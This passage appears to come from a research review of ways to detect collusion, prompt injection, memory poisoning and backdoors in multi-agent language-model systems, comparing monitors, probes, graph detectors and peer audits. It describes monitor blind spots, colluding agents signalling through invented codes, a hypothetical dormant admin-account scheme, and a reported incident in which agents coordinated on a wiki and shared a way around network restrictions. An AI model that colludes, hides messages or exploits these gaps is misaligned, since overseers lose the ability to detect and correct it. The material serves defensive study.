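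Wang and colleagues saw this when they tested three screens on errors planted in the work of randomly chosen agents. The screens were a full language-model judge, a small general-purpose model, and Jev, a model built to return short decisions instead of text. Jev caught 95% of the errors in mathematics and 91% in programming, close to the judge's 97% and 92%. The small model caught only 61% and 45%. It raised fewer false alarms than the others and used fewer large-model tokens than Jev on the tasks with planted errors, but the accuracy of the final programming answers was only 48%, compared with 85% with Jev. The token counts exclude the screens' own usage, though Jev's fees were only about 2% of the cost of the large model.

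The same experiments provide a later test of MAS-Shield. When errors were planted, MAS-Shield raised accuracy on the mathematics questions from 47% to 91%, using 9,746 tokens per task. Debate reached 98% but used 20,563 tokens. MAS-Shield took 40.5 seconds per task, compared with 24.6 for the undefended network. This delay is much larger than the one its own paper reports. The two studies used different tasks and models, so an overseer should measure the delay in its own network rather than rely on either figure.

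### Rules that choose which actions an auditor sees

A screen can use fixed rules instead of a model. The gated audit in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* checks every action against such rules before the agent carries it out, which takes almost no compute. Some rules match a single action, such as a shell command that fits a pattern. Others match a sequence in one agent's log, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. When a rule matches, the action is paused while an auditor reads the agent's recent records and judges it "benign", "suspicious" or "malicious". The run is flagged after one malicious verdict or three suspicious ones.

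Zhang, Yang and Xu did not write the rules by hand. They started with a rule that audits any action that changes something or sends information out, then had a language model revise both the rules and the auditor's instructions. They kept a revision only if it raised this objective:

J = TPR − FPR − λ · C/C₀

TPR and FPR are the detection and false-alarm rates, C/C₀ is token use relative to the starting rules, and λ, set to 0.1, is the weight on token use. After five revisions, the detection rate on the training runs rose from 47.5% to 95%.

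On tasks not used to tune it, the gated audit used about 70% fewer calls and tokens than an audit of every action, but it caught only 59 of the 81 harmful runs, compared with 66 for the full audit. It missed ten harmful runs that the full audit caught, and caught three that the full audit missed.

The rules caused only five of the ten misses. They skipped a software upgrade and a programming call that were not on their keyword lists, a final report that no rule covered, and two browser clicks. The benchmark records clicks by element number, so the rules could not identify what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the auditor reviewed the relevant actions but judged them too mildly or gave too few verdicts of "suspicious".

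The flagging rule also favours the full audit, because an auditor that checks more often has more chances to collect three suspicious verdicts. When Zhang and colleagues counted only malicious verdicts, detection was 61.7% for the full audit and 63.0% for the gated one. The full audit's advantage therefore came from adding up weak signals, not from finding clear harm that the gate had skipped. Weak signals matter for detecting collusion, where each step may look only slightly odd.

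The tuned system's 5.9% false-alarm rate on the test set (4 of 68 harmless runs) calls for caution, because the rate was 24.2% on a separate set of validation runs (8 of 33), double the untuned rules' 12.1% on the same runs. Five of the eight validation false alarms came from adding up repeated suspicious verdicts on harmless runs. The samples are small, but across 980 harmless runs, a 24.2% rate would mean 237 false alarms and about 79 hours of human review at 20 minutes each, compared with 58 false alarms and 19 hours at 5.9%.

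The second concern is that 14 of the 59 detections happened only because the auditor's provider refused to process the request, and the researchers counted each refusal as a flag. Without these refusals, detection could have been as low as 55.6%, compared with 64.2% for the full audit. Counting refusals as flags is sensible in deployment, but it makes the result depend on a provider's safety filter, which can change at any time.

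The researchers address gaps in the rules by revising them with examples of harm that the last version missed. This works for gaps that have already shown up in the training data. They also tested the system in two simulated multi-agent networks, where attackers tried to obtain a secret key or destroy a data store. The gated audit flagged all 20 attacks and raised no false alarms in 20 harmless runs. It used 82% fewer tokens than the full audit in one network and 86% fewer in the other. But these attacks ended in an action that a rule can easily recognise, and the harmless runs contained no legitimate sensitive operations that might have confused the auditor. The writer and the releaser would be harder to catch. A rule could stop the releaser's change of settings, but each sequence rule covers only one agent's log, so none would connect that change to the account the writer had planted.

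The rules should also only select what the auditor reads, not give verdicts. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested a system in which 847 text-matching rules classified high-confidence cases as harmful or harmless and passed the rest to a language model.

| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 86.1% | 77.8% |
| Rules first, then the model for unclear cases | 75.9% | 44.4% |
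| Language model alone | 95.4% | 5.6% |

The combination was worse than the model alone on both measures, because the model never received the cases that the rules had misclassified with high confidence. Only 40% of the combination's detections came within three steps after the agent's first harmful action, compared with 89% for the model alone. Ordinary code often triggered the rules earlier in the run.

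### When checking doubtful cases is worse than checking at random

Checking the cases that look most doubtful can work worse than checking cases at random. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculate exactly when this happens in a simple model. Nine agents vote yes or no, and the majority decides. Each agent is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases they all rely on the same bad evidence and are wrong much more often. A checker that errs 2% of the time can replace the majority's verdict, but the budget covers about a quarter of the cases.

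| How often agents are wrong when the evidence is bad | Error, no checks | Error, checking close votes | Error, checking at random | Error, checking where the expected gain is highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.57% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 11.75% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

Checking close votes works best when the evidence is moderately bad. When the evidence is very bad, 24% of the agents' unanimous verdicts are wrong. Checking only close votes misses these errors, so random checks work better. The software team's agents also agreed on the currency mistake, so an auditor that looked only for disagreement would have passed it.

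The best rule in the model ranks cases by expected gain, which is the chance that the majority is wrong minus the chance that the checker is wrong. These chances are known in the model, but an overseer has to estimate them. Krishnamaneni and Kurni suggest checking a sample of cases from every level of agreement, including unanimous ones, against trusted answers. Using part of the budget for random checks would provide this sample and limit the damage from a bad rule. Error in the model varies linearly with the share of the budget given to each method, so an equal split between close votes and random cases gives 8.5% error with moderately bad evidence and 9.7% with very bad evidence. An equal split never gives the best result, but an overseer can choose it without knowing how bad the shared evidence is.

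## The case for detectors that need few or no auditor calls

An overseer can also compare every pair of agents without calling a language model for each pair. This kind of detector turns each agent's record into a vector (a list of numbers) once, then compares the vectors by arithmetic. The number of comparisons still grows quadratically with the number of agents, but each one takes almost no computation.

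Suppose a network has 1,200 agents and the detector describes each with 5,120 numbers, the size of the internal state of Qwen3-32B, a freely downloadable model with 32 billion parameters. Comparing two agents takes about 5,120 multiplications, so comparing all 719,400 pairs takes about 3.7 billion. Qwen3-32B needs roughly 32 billion multiplications to process a single token, and if each agent's log is 10,000 tokens long, a pairwise audit would read 14.4 billion tokens. At that log length, the network would need about 125 billion agents before the comparisons took as much computation as reading every log once.

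A comparison is limited to the information the vectors preserve. If the vectors for the writer and the releaser encode that both did ordinary work on the shop, but not the name of the dormant account, no calculation on them will connect the two agents. Existing detectors differ mainly in whether they turn the agents' messages, their models' internal activations, or their actions into numbers.

### Graph detectors

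Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, describe a detector that runs after each round of conversation:

1. A small embedding model turns each agent's text so far into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same for the messages between each pair of connected agents.
2. A graph neural network updates each agent's vector using the vectors and messages of the agents it hears from. After two updates, the vector also reflects agents two steps away.
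3. A classifier turns each final vector into the probability that the agent is compromised.
4. The system cuts the outgoing links of the agents it flags, so their messages no longer reach anyone.

G-Safeguard's neural network learns from runs labelled to show which agents the researchers attacked. The attacks were false instructions in an agent's prompt, malicious tool results, and false entries in an agent's memory. In a chain of agents running GPT-4o mini, false instructions succeeded 29% of the time at the start and 46% after three rounds. With G-Safeguard, they succeeded 27.5% of the time after three rounds, so the defence stopped the attack from spreading but undid little of the initial damage.

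Labels are a problem for an overseer who doesn't know what the next attack will look like. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, train only on normal runs. They create artificial anomalies by adding random noise to some agents' vectors, then teach a small network to place normal agents close together and the altered ones far away. Each agent's vector combines its own text, the average of its neighbours' and the average of the whole network's. The anomaly score of agent i compares it with all N agents:

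Score(i) = −(1/N) · Σ sim(z_i, z_j)

Here z_i is the agent's final vector, and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Suppose there are five agents, with a similarity of 0.8 between agents that behave alike and 0.2 between agents that don't. If one agent misbehaves, its average similarity is 0.36, compared with 0.72 for the others. If two misbehave in the same way, the averages are closer, at 0.48 and 0.60. If three do, the two honest agents look abnormal. The method therefore works best when only a small minority of agents misbehave.

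XG-Guard also learns from normal behaviour only. Like the other two, it acts after an agent has produced something harmful. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, check a message before its recipient reads it. They add the message to the recipient's vector and use a graph neural network to estimate how it would change the other agents' vectors and the state of the whole network. A second network, which has learned to reconstruct normal states, then tries to reconstruct the result. It does this badly for states unlike those it learned from, so a large error suggests a harmful message. SAIGuard flags a message if the error exceeds this threshold for any agent or for the network as a whole:

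Threshold = median + k · 1.4826 · MAD

The median is the middle error in normal runs, and the MAD is the median distance of those errors from that median. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation, and k is 3. SAIGuard blocks a flagged message that comes from outside, but if someone has altered a message between two agents, it asks the sender to write a new one.

Shi and colleagues compared all four detectors against three attacks in teams of eight agents. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over four network shapes, and the team's accuracy on its tasks.

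| Defence | Prompt injection | Tool attack | Memory poisoning | Altered messages | Average | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 54.1 | 51.2 | 14.0 | 34.6 | 63.8 |
| BlindGuard | 12.5 | 28.1 | 39.8 | 0.8 | 20.3 | 76.1 |
| G-Safeguard | 9.4 | 18.1 | 39.7 | 2.3 | 17.4 | 79.5 |
| XG-Guard | 9.1 | 17.5 | 39.0 | 0.5 | 16.5 | 80.1 |
| SAIGuard | 8.5 | 9.6 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 89.8 |

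Labels seem to matter little here, since XG-Guard did slightly better without them than G-Safeguard did with them. About 80% of SAIGuard's lead over XG-Guard comes from memory poisoning, where stopping a false entry before an agent uses it helps. The two are nearly level on prompt injection. SAIGuard also kept attack success lowest in networks of 20, 50 and 80 agents, though its developers ran all these tests.

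A small experiment by the same researchers supports measuring the network as a whole. After an attack on one of six agents, no agent's vector changed by more than 3%, but the combined vector changed by 52%. Part of that gap may be arithmetic. If the agents' vectors point in different directions, they largely cancel when combined, so a small change is large in proportion to what remains.

These results are good evidence for graph detectors as a defence against hostile content that spreads, but weak evidence about collusion. The attacks inserted content that changed what the agents' text was about, whereas the writer and the releaser leave text that looks like everyone else's. An honest mistake can be just as hard to detect, since a brief with prices in euros will have almost the same vector as one with prices in cents.

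### Probes and how to combine their scores

Activations are numbers that a model computes anyway as the agent works, so a simple probe that reads them adds very little cost. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, built a benchmark called NARCBench to test whether probes can detect collusion. It has three tiers, each with matching runs in which nobody colludes:

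- Core has 50 scenarios in which four agents discuss a decision and vote. Two of them have agreed in private to push for the worse option.
- Transfer has 36 scenarios with other kinds of teamwork, such as code review, stock analysis and news writing. In one kind, a programmer plants a flaw and a tester writes tests that avoid it.
- Stego has 20 games of blackjack. One player tracks which cards have gone and signals the count to a partner through casual remarks, using a code the two have just invented. In one game, a question meant that the partner should sit out, and an enthusiastic remark meant a large bet.

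The researchers trained their probes only on Core. A probe of this kind is a direction in the space of activations that separates colluding agents from honest ones, and an agent's score is how far its activations lie along that direction. The four agents' scores or activations then have to become one verdict on the run. Rose and colleagues tried five ways to do this:

- Peak Suspicion takes the highest score.
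- Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest.
- The Asymmetry Probe feeds the scores' variance, range, split and mean to a small classifier.
- Sorted Concatenation puts the agents in order of score, joins their activations into one long vector and classifies that.
- Activation Alignment ignores the scores and averages the cosine similarity of the activations over all pairs.

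Suppose the scores are 2.1, 1.8, 0.3 and 0.2. Peak Suspicion gives 2.1 and Deception Split gives 1.95 − 0.25 = 1.7. If the second score were 0.4 instead of 1.8, Peak Suspicion would still give 2.1, but Deception Split would fall to 1.0, because only one agent would have a high score.

Deception Split needs to know how many agents collude. The theory behind it also covers coalitions of unknown size, and it removes the exponential count of possible coalitions. For each possible coalition, one can compare how probable the scores are if that group colludes with how probable they are if nobody does. Assume that honest agents' scores are independent and follow a normal distribution with variance σ², and that collusion raises each colluder's score by the same unknown amount. The best candidate of size k is then always the k agents with the highest scores. The logarithm of its likelihood ratio is:

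log Λ = k(n − k) · D_k² / (2nσ²)

D_k is the average of the k highest scores minus the average of the rest. In the example, k = 2 gives 2 × 2 × 1.7² = 11.6 before the division, and k = 3 gives 3 × 1 × 1.2² = 4.3, so the test picks the pair. For 100 agents, the overseer sorts the scores and tries 98 coalition sizes instead of searching more than 10³⁰ coalitions. The assumptions are strong, though. Agents in one conversation influence one another, so independence will generally fail, as Rose and colleagues note.

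### How well the probes work on unseen scenarios

The results use AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen collusive run higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. On Core topics left out of training, four of the five methods reached 1.00 for every model. The table shows how probes trained on Core performed on the other two tiers.

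| Model | Transfer, average of five methods | Transfer, best method | Stego, average | Stego, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.87 | 0.93 (Asymmetry Probe) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.78 | 0.88 (Deception Split) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.75 | 0.86 (Asymmetry Probe) | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.64 | 0.72 (Activation Alignment) | 0.71 | 0.99 |

An overseer shouldn't expect to match the best methods' figures, because the researchers identified those methods after seeing the results. On Transfer, Activation Alignment was the best method for GPT-OSS-20B and the worst for the other three models. Rose and colleagues argue that no single test is likely to be best everywhere, since the right one depends on how many agents collude and how much each one's score changes.

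A method can also have a high AUROC but a low detection rate. With Llama on Transfer and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best method caught 38% of the collusive runs. Among 1,000 runs of which 20 are collusive, it would catch about eight of the 20 and flag about ten harmless runs. On Stego, Activation Alignment caught every collusive game at the same 1% setting. But the test had only 20 harmless games, so even with no false alarms among them, the true false-alarm rate could be up to about 14%.

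Larger groups are a more serious problem. With two colluders in a group of eight agents rather than four, the best method on Transfer scored 0.64 for Qwen3-32B, and the other four ranged from 0.45 to 0.58. Scores on Stego stayed near 1.00. One reason to expect detection to be harder in larger groups is that each extra honest agent might score high by chance. If each honest agent has a 1% chance of passing the threshold, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 will. The overseer then has to raise the threshold, which means missing weaker signals.

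The agents in NARCBench are instructed to collude. In a further test without such instructions, two agents had to check each other's work, but a bug kept them from seeing enough of it. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent approved work anyway. Sorted Concatenation scored 0.73 on these rounds, and three of the other methods did no better than chance. A probe trained to recognise instructed collusion may therefore miss agents that collude without being told to. Reading the agents' text might not help either, since they mentioned the collusion explicitly in only two of the 229 cases. Rose and colleagues are unsure whether the agents colluded on purpose or just judged badly.

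### What language-model judges caught in the same games

Stego is meant to defeat an auditor that reads only the public conversation. Rose and colleagues tested this with two judges, Qwen3-32B and the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5. They varied how much each judge knew about the scheme. The card-counting examples used different codes from those in the test.

| Judge | What the judge received | Collusive games caught, of 20 | Harmless games flagged, of 20 |
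|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | General instructions | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description of card counting | 3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description and card-counting examples | 2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Examples from Core | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | General instructions | 20 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description of card counting | 19 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description and card-counting examples | 20 | 0 |
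| Claude Sonnet 5 | Examples from Core | 11 | 0 |

The text apparently contained enough evidence, because Claude Sonnet 5 made no mistakes once it had examples of the right kind. The small judge couldn't benefit from the same examples. Rose and colleagues consider the last row the fair comparison with the probes, which had also seen only Core. In that comparison the probes did better, though 11 out of 20 is compatible with a true detection rate from about 32% to 77%.

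Each of Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts covered a whole game, so it didn't need a separate call for each of the six pairs of players. Its success therefore supports making one good call on a joint transcript rather than auditing each pair. The examples are harder to obtain, because an overseer must already know what kind of collusion to expect in order to supply them.

### Who can use probes

Probes need access to activations, which a customer who rents a model through a company's interface does not have. Rose and colleagues list four groups that do:

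- companies that run all the agents in their own products
- developers and outside testers who examine a model before release
- anyone who runs an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters are public
- providers, which can run probes on their own models even when customers can't.

A network with agents from several providers is harder to cover. Activations from different models are not comparable, because the models use different internal coordinates. Each provider could in principle report a score for its own agents, but someone would still have to make the scores comparable.

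### Scoring pairs without labels

Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, use activations to score each pair, with no examples of collusion at all. Their method, J-PACT, starts from a technique that translates a model's internal state into words the model could go on to produce. It describes each agent's state as a weighted mix of at most 25 words, or concepts, and then measures which concepts two agents share with each other but not with the rest. If z_i is the share of a concept in agent i's mix, the calculation for agents i and j is:

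g_ij = √(z_i · z_j)

r_ij = g_ij − average of g between i or j and each other agent (or 0 if this is negative)

Suppose the concept "conceal" makes up 16% of agent A's mix, 9% of B's, 1% of C's and none of D's. Then g is 0.12 for A and B, 0.04 for A and C, 0.03 for B and C, and 0 for any pair with D. The average g over the four pairs that join A or B to C or D is 0.0175, so r for A and B is about 0.10. If all four agents had the same share, r would be 0, so a concept that comes from the common task drops out. J-PACT averages r over the concepts that the pair shares more than others do, over the model's layers and over the rounds of conversation. The run's score is that of its highest-scoring pair.

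In an analysis of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, comparing pairs of agents lost some detections but removed most of the false alarms. Just before replying, 86% of colluders in Core had concepts of misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in their internal state, but so did 33% of the same agents when given honest instructions. Molinari and Bettineschi then counted only concepts that two agents shared with nobody else. They found such concepts in the colluding pair in 70% of collusive runs, and in at least one pair in 8% of harmless runs. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the concept words from the same colluders' internal states.

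The next table gives J-PACT's AUROC, averaged over four models. The word list is a simpler detector that measures how strongly an agent's state matches 18 words such as "secretly" and "decode".

| Detector | Core | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARCBench probes, trained with labels | 0.993 | 0.729 | 0.999 |
| J-PACT | 0.921 | 0.519 | 0.991 |
| Word list | 0.745 | 0.652 | 1.000 |

J-PACT does well on Core and Stego but no better than chance on Transfer. It assumes that honest agents are interchangeable, so that only colluding agents have something special in common. In Transfer the agents have different jobs, and honest agents with related jobs share concepts too. The same problem arises in the software team, where the two writers would share many concepts that the planner and the releaser lack. J-PACT might flag the two writers instead of the colluding writer and releaser. J-PACT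 also had only one round of data on Transfer, and its AUROC rose with more rounds on the other two, from 0.78 after one round to 0.92 after three on Core and from 0.88 after one to 0.99 after seven on Stego.

In the collusive runs that J-PACT flagged at a false-alarm rate of 5%, it named either the colluding pair or the pair formed by the other two agents in 99% of Core runs and 100% of Stego runs. Chance would give 33%, because two of the six pairs count as correct. J-PACT can't reliably tell these two pairs apart, since with four agents it subtracts the same average from both. A human reviewer therefore has two pairs to examine, which is useful in a group of four, but these results don't show how well the method would pick one pair out of the 4,950 in a network of 100. The method also requires all the agents to run on the same model.

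### A statistical test on a real incident

An overseer without access to activations can still look for patterns in what agents do. A case from 2026 is an unusually large test of this approach. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) reports that thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models found a small German wiki and used it as a message board for about six weeks. They shared answers to timed research questions and a way around the restrictions on their network access. A volunteer moderator spent weeks deleting their posts by hand. The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, documented the incident and released the data.

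The data contain 14,591 revisions (saved edits of a page) and 3,103 labelled agent identities. Auditing every pair of identities once would take 4.8 million calls. Murtuza ran a permutation test, which needs no auditor calls. The test counts the pairs of revisions made to the same page within 24 hours by two different agents. It then shuffles the agents' names across the revisions 2,000 times and recounts each time. If the real count is higher than almost all the shuffled ones, different agents edit the same pages close together more often than chance would explain.

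The first version of the test would have seemed to find strong evidence of coordination in any data. Murtuza had reused a list that contained only pairs of edits by different agents, so the real count was 2,286,667 out of 2,286,667, which no shuffle could exceed. Suppose agent A edits a page twice and B edits it once, all on one day. Two of the three pairs of edits are by different agents. If the list leaves out the pair made up of A's two edits, the real count is two out of two, and shuffling the names can only keep it there or lower it. The p-value was 1 in 2,001, or about 0.0005, the smallest that 2,000 shuffles can produce. Murtuza noticed the error because the count and the total were identical.

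In the corrected test, 24,052 of 27,162 pairs (89%) were by different agents. With 606 agents in the test, the shuffles gave an even higher share, so the result was significant in the opposite direction. Agents tended to make several edits in a row to their own pages, and this pattern dominated the count.

The agents were nevertheless communicating on a large scale. Of the 13,692 revisions in the main analysis, 4,320 (31.6%) contained the language of relay messages, such as status requests, references to numbered rounds, and sign-offs with an agent's name. Murtuza's first keyword search had found only 33 because it looked for general words such as "message" and "reply". Reading samples of the text revealed the words the agents used.

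The permutation test missed this because it measured timing on shared pages, not content. An agent can read a message without leaving an edit, or act on it somewhere else. Murtuza adds that the test had limited power to detect moderate coordination among so many agents. The test also left out eight very busy pages, which would have supplied 95% of all the pairs. One of them was almost certainly the wiki's front page, which the agents vandalised repeatedly. Quadratic growth can be a problem even for a statistic that makes no model calls, since one page with 2,327 revisions has up to 2.7 million pairs.

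A statistic that needs few or no auditor calls therefore has to be combined with some reading of the underlying text, but a small sample can be enough. Relay language appeared in 31.6% of the revisions, so an auditor that read ten at random would have had a 98% chance of seeing at least one example. Finding rare collusion would take far more reading, but here the overseer only needed to learn that the test was measuring the wrong thing.

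### Measuring the damage to the operator's goal

*Colosseum* measures collusion by its effect on the task. It gives agents problems in which the operator's reward depends on the combination of their actions. It then calculates the regret, the best possible reward minus the reward the agents achieved, without an auditor having to read anything.

Suppose the software team's two writers each choose which page of the shop to work on. The operator needs both pages but loses more if nobody works on the payments page.

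| First writer | Second writer | Operator's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Search | 10 | 0 |
| Search | Payments | 10 | 0 |
| Payments | Payments | 6 | 4 |
| Search | Search | 3 | 7 |

If the writers privately agree that both will take the search page because it is easier, the regret is 7. Each choice is reasonable on its own, since either writer could take the search page without harming the operator as long as the other took the payments page. The harm comes from the combination of choices, which regret measures directly.

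*Colosseum* reports cases of "collusion on paper", in which agents used their messages to plan collusion but often chose actions that did little harm to the joint task. If one of the writers breaks the agreement and works on payments, the regret is 0. An auditor that reads the messages would still raise an alarm, but an overseer who looks only at regret would see nothing wrong. Both checks are useful, because agents that fail to carry out a plan today may manage it later.

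The opposite case, in which the messages look innocent but the regret is 7, is harder to interpret. The writers may have used a hidden channel, or each may have wrongly assumed that the other would take payments. Regret measures how much the operator lost but not why, so a high value is a reason to read the logs but doesn't prove collusion.

Outside a test environment, the overseer would also have to assign a numerical value to every outcome that matters. A shop with a dormant administrator account might sell as well as any other, so its regret would be 0 unless the reward included security. Finding the best possible reward can also take a lot of computation. If each of 100 agents has two options, there are about 10³⁰ combinations. Many problems have a structure that makes the search easier, but the overseer may still have to settle for an estimate. If that estimate is too low, some of the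 harm from collusion will not show up as regret.

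## The case for having agents audit one another

One argument for having agents audit one another is that a central auditor is a single point of failure. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) point out in *TRUST* that prompt injection or systematic bias in a central auditor can affect every verdict. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues argue that a central evaluator also has to understand the whole field, such as medicine or trading, while each agent already has the context for its role. Companies whose agents work together may also refuse, for privacy reasons, to give one auditor all their logs. Finally, many agents can work on the audit at once.

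The main drawback is that there may be no one who can see the whole task or make every agent behave correctly, a problem that *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) attributes to the lack of central coordination. This makes it hard to find a scheme split between two agents, such as the one involving the dormant account.

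### Total cost and cost per auditor

If each of n agents reviews every other, there are n(n − 1) reviews, twice the number of pairs, because A reviews B and B reviews A. The work is divided among the agents, so each does only n − 1 reviews, but the total still grows quadratically. If each agent reviews only a fixed number k of the others, the total is kn, which grows linearly.

| 100 agents, 10,000 tokens per log | Reviews per agent | Total reviews | Tokens read per agent | Total tokens read |
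|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each reviews all the others | 99 | 9,900 | 990,000 | 99 million |
| Each reviews 5 others | 5 | 500 | 50,000 | 5 million |

Auditing every pair takes 99 million tokens whether the agents or a central overseer do it, so an operator who pays for all the agents saves nothing by giving them the work. The agents may finish sooner, but a central overseer could also run its calls in parallel.

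If each agent reviews five logs, the agents miss most pairs. Only an agent that receives both the writer's and the releaser's logs can connect the account to the change of settings. If the overseer assigns reviews at random, there is about an 18% chance that at least one of the 98 other agents receives both. A central auditor that spent the same 5 million tokens on separate random pairs would check only 5% of all pairs. The agents cover more pairs because each reads five logs together, and a central auditor could do the same.

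Margalit and colleagues had 12 models grade one another's answers in a full mutual review. The models gave one another 55,440 scores in each of three test conditions, and judging took 9.4 hours in total. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common falsehoods, the models' average scores from their peers tracked their accuracy more closely than the scores they gave themselves, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.54 respectively.

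However, these correlations are for whole models, while an auditor has to judge individual cases. When a human graded 540 individual answers to the models' own questions, the correlation with peer scores was only 0.52. Margalit and colleagues suggest smaller panels of judges for larger groups, but they did not test how few reviews would be enough.

### Checking whether the reasoning fits the answer

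*PeerGuard* (Fan and Li, 2025) uses mutual review to find backdoors, which are hidden instructions that make a model misbehave when its input contains a trigger. In the paper's tests, a compromised agent chose option C whenever a multiple-choice question contained the letters "cf". Each agent writes out its reasoning in a set format and gives an answer, and the other agent checks whether the reasoning and the answer contradict each other. In one example, an agent reasoned correctly that gravity keeps the planets in orbit, then chose the option that said "electrical".

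Across two models and four sets of questions, PeerGuard detected between 77% and 97% of the triggered answers and flagged less than 9% of the harmless ones. The detection rate depended on the reasoning format, dropping to between 39% and 77% when agents received only an instruction to think step by step.

PeerGuard worked about as well when both agents had the backdoor, because the backdoor changed their answers to triggered questions but left them able to check each other. This is weak evidence about collusion, since nobody had instructed the agents to protect each other. The method also relies on finding a contradiction between an agent's explanation and its output, and the writer's explanation that the dormant account is a testing aid is consistent with the code.

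All these tests used two agents. In a larger group, every agent checks every other, so the number of checks grows quadratically with the number of agents. PeerGuard used more tokens than BRA-Audit in the AgentsNet comparison described earlier.

### Letting the agents name the culprit

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested whether the agents that carried out a task can work out what made it fail. POIROT, their protocol, has five phases:

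1. A model outside the group lists every component in which a failure could begin, including software, hardware and people.
2. Each agent reviews its own work and notes anything suspicious in the work of others.
3. The agents read one another's reports and ask questions.
4. Each agent privately votes for the component or components it blames.
5. The system adds up the votes.

The tests compared POIROT with a single evaluator that read the record in one call. They used 121 natural failures from the Who&When benchmark, and faults planted in a simulated rehabilitation clinic and in the 12-agent trading network. Each of these three test sets was run with three models, giving nine configurations. The full protocol beat the single evaluator in eight, and a basic form without phase 3 beat it in all nine. The table shows how often each method named exactly the right components, and how many times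 more tokens each version of POIROT used than the single evaluator.

| Failures | Model | Single evaluator | Basic form | Full protocol | Cost, basic | Cost, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 30.6% | 55.4% | 57.9% | – | 10× |
| Who&When | GPT-OSS 120B | 40.5% | 47.9% | 53.7% | – | 14× |
| Who&When | GPT-OSS 20B | 36.4% | 49.6% | 50.4% | – | 13× |
| Clinic | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.3% | 63.3% | 42.0% | 4.7× | 9.4× |
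| Clinic | GPT-OSS 120B | 32.0% | 46.7% | 29.3% | 6.8× | 10.6× |
| Clinic | GPT-OSS 20B | 12.7% | 30.7% | 18.7% | 5.7× | 10.5× |
| Trading | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.9% | 85.3% | 66.7% | 14× | 82× |
| Trading | GPT-OSS 120B | 33.3% | 83.3% | 48.0% | 23× | 111× |
| Trading | GPT-OSS 20B | 40.2% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 19× | 78× |

Phase 3 is the most expensive phase because every question requires resending the agent's whole context. It also contributes least to accuracy. On Who&When it made no significant difference, and in the other two settings accuracy was 12 to 35 points lower with it.

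In the trading network, most of the harm came from sharing the reports. The network's data feed contains a harmless oddity, financial results dated in the future, which most agents mentioned. When the agents voted independently, they usually blamed the real culprit. After reading the reports, many kept the culprit in their vote but added the Fundamentals Analyst, which uses that feed. The analyst then got at least as many votes as the culprit. With GPT-OSS 120B, accuracy fell from 83% to 34%, and letting the agents question one another recovered only 14 of the 49 points lost.

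The clinic results support the argument from local knowledge. When a fault involved the doctor who starts the process, the single evaluator found the exact cause in only 3 of 180 runs, because it usually blamed someone later in the chain or nobody. The agents using the full protocol found it in 45. The planner's currency mistake is this kind of error.

The comparison gives POIROT two advantages. Every agent read each record twice, while the single evaluator read it once, so asking one central auditor repeatedly might produce some of the same gain. POIROT's final count also always selects as many agents as there are culprits, whereas the single evaluator could name none.

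POIROT also did badly on the fault most like deliberate sabotage, in which a trading agent assigned to argue for buying a stock pretended to do so while undermining the argument. The full protocol identified this agent in only 3 of 51 runs.

POIROT would use a lot of tokens in large networks. With the GPT-OSS models, each trading agent's self-review used about as many tokens as the single evaluator's whole audit. If 100 agents each read a joint record of a million tokens twice, they would use 200 million tokens, about double the total for the pairwise audit. Although each agent would make only two calls, total tokens would grow quadratically because the record gets longer as the network grows.

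### Dividing one record among many auditors

TRUST gives each auditor only part of a record. It breaks the reasoning into pieces at five levels, from the overall goal down to single operations. Programs check simple pieces such as arithmetic, while language models and people check harder ones. Several auditors vote on each piece, submitting their votes in encoded form and revealing them later so that nobody can copy. A piece passes if enough auditors vote that it is correct, and the whole record passes if the passing pieces carry a large enough share of the total weight.

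Suppose a record is split into 20 pieces, and a panel of five people decides by majority vote whether each piece is correct. In an example from Huang and colleagues, 10% of human auditors are malicious and always vote wrongly, and honest ones make mistakes 30% of the time. Each vote is then right with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, and each panel is right 73% of the time. The panels have a 99.3% chance of judging at least half of the 20 pieces correctly.

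This kind of averaging is better for judging whether a record is sound overall than for finding one hidden act. If 19 of 20 equally weighted pieces are sound and one contains the dormant account, the auditors can reject that piece and the record will still pass, unless the required share is above 95%.

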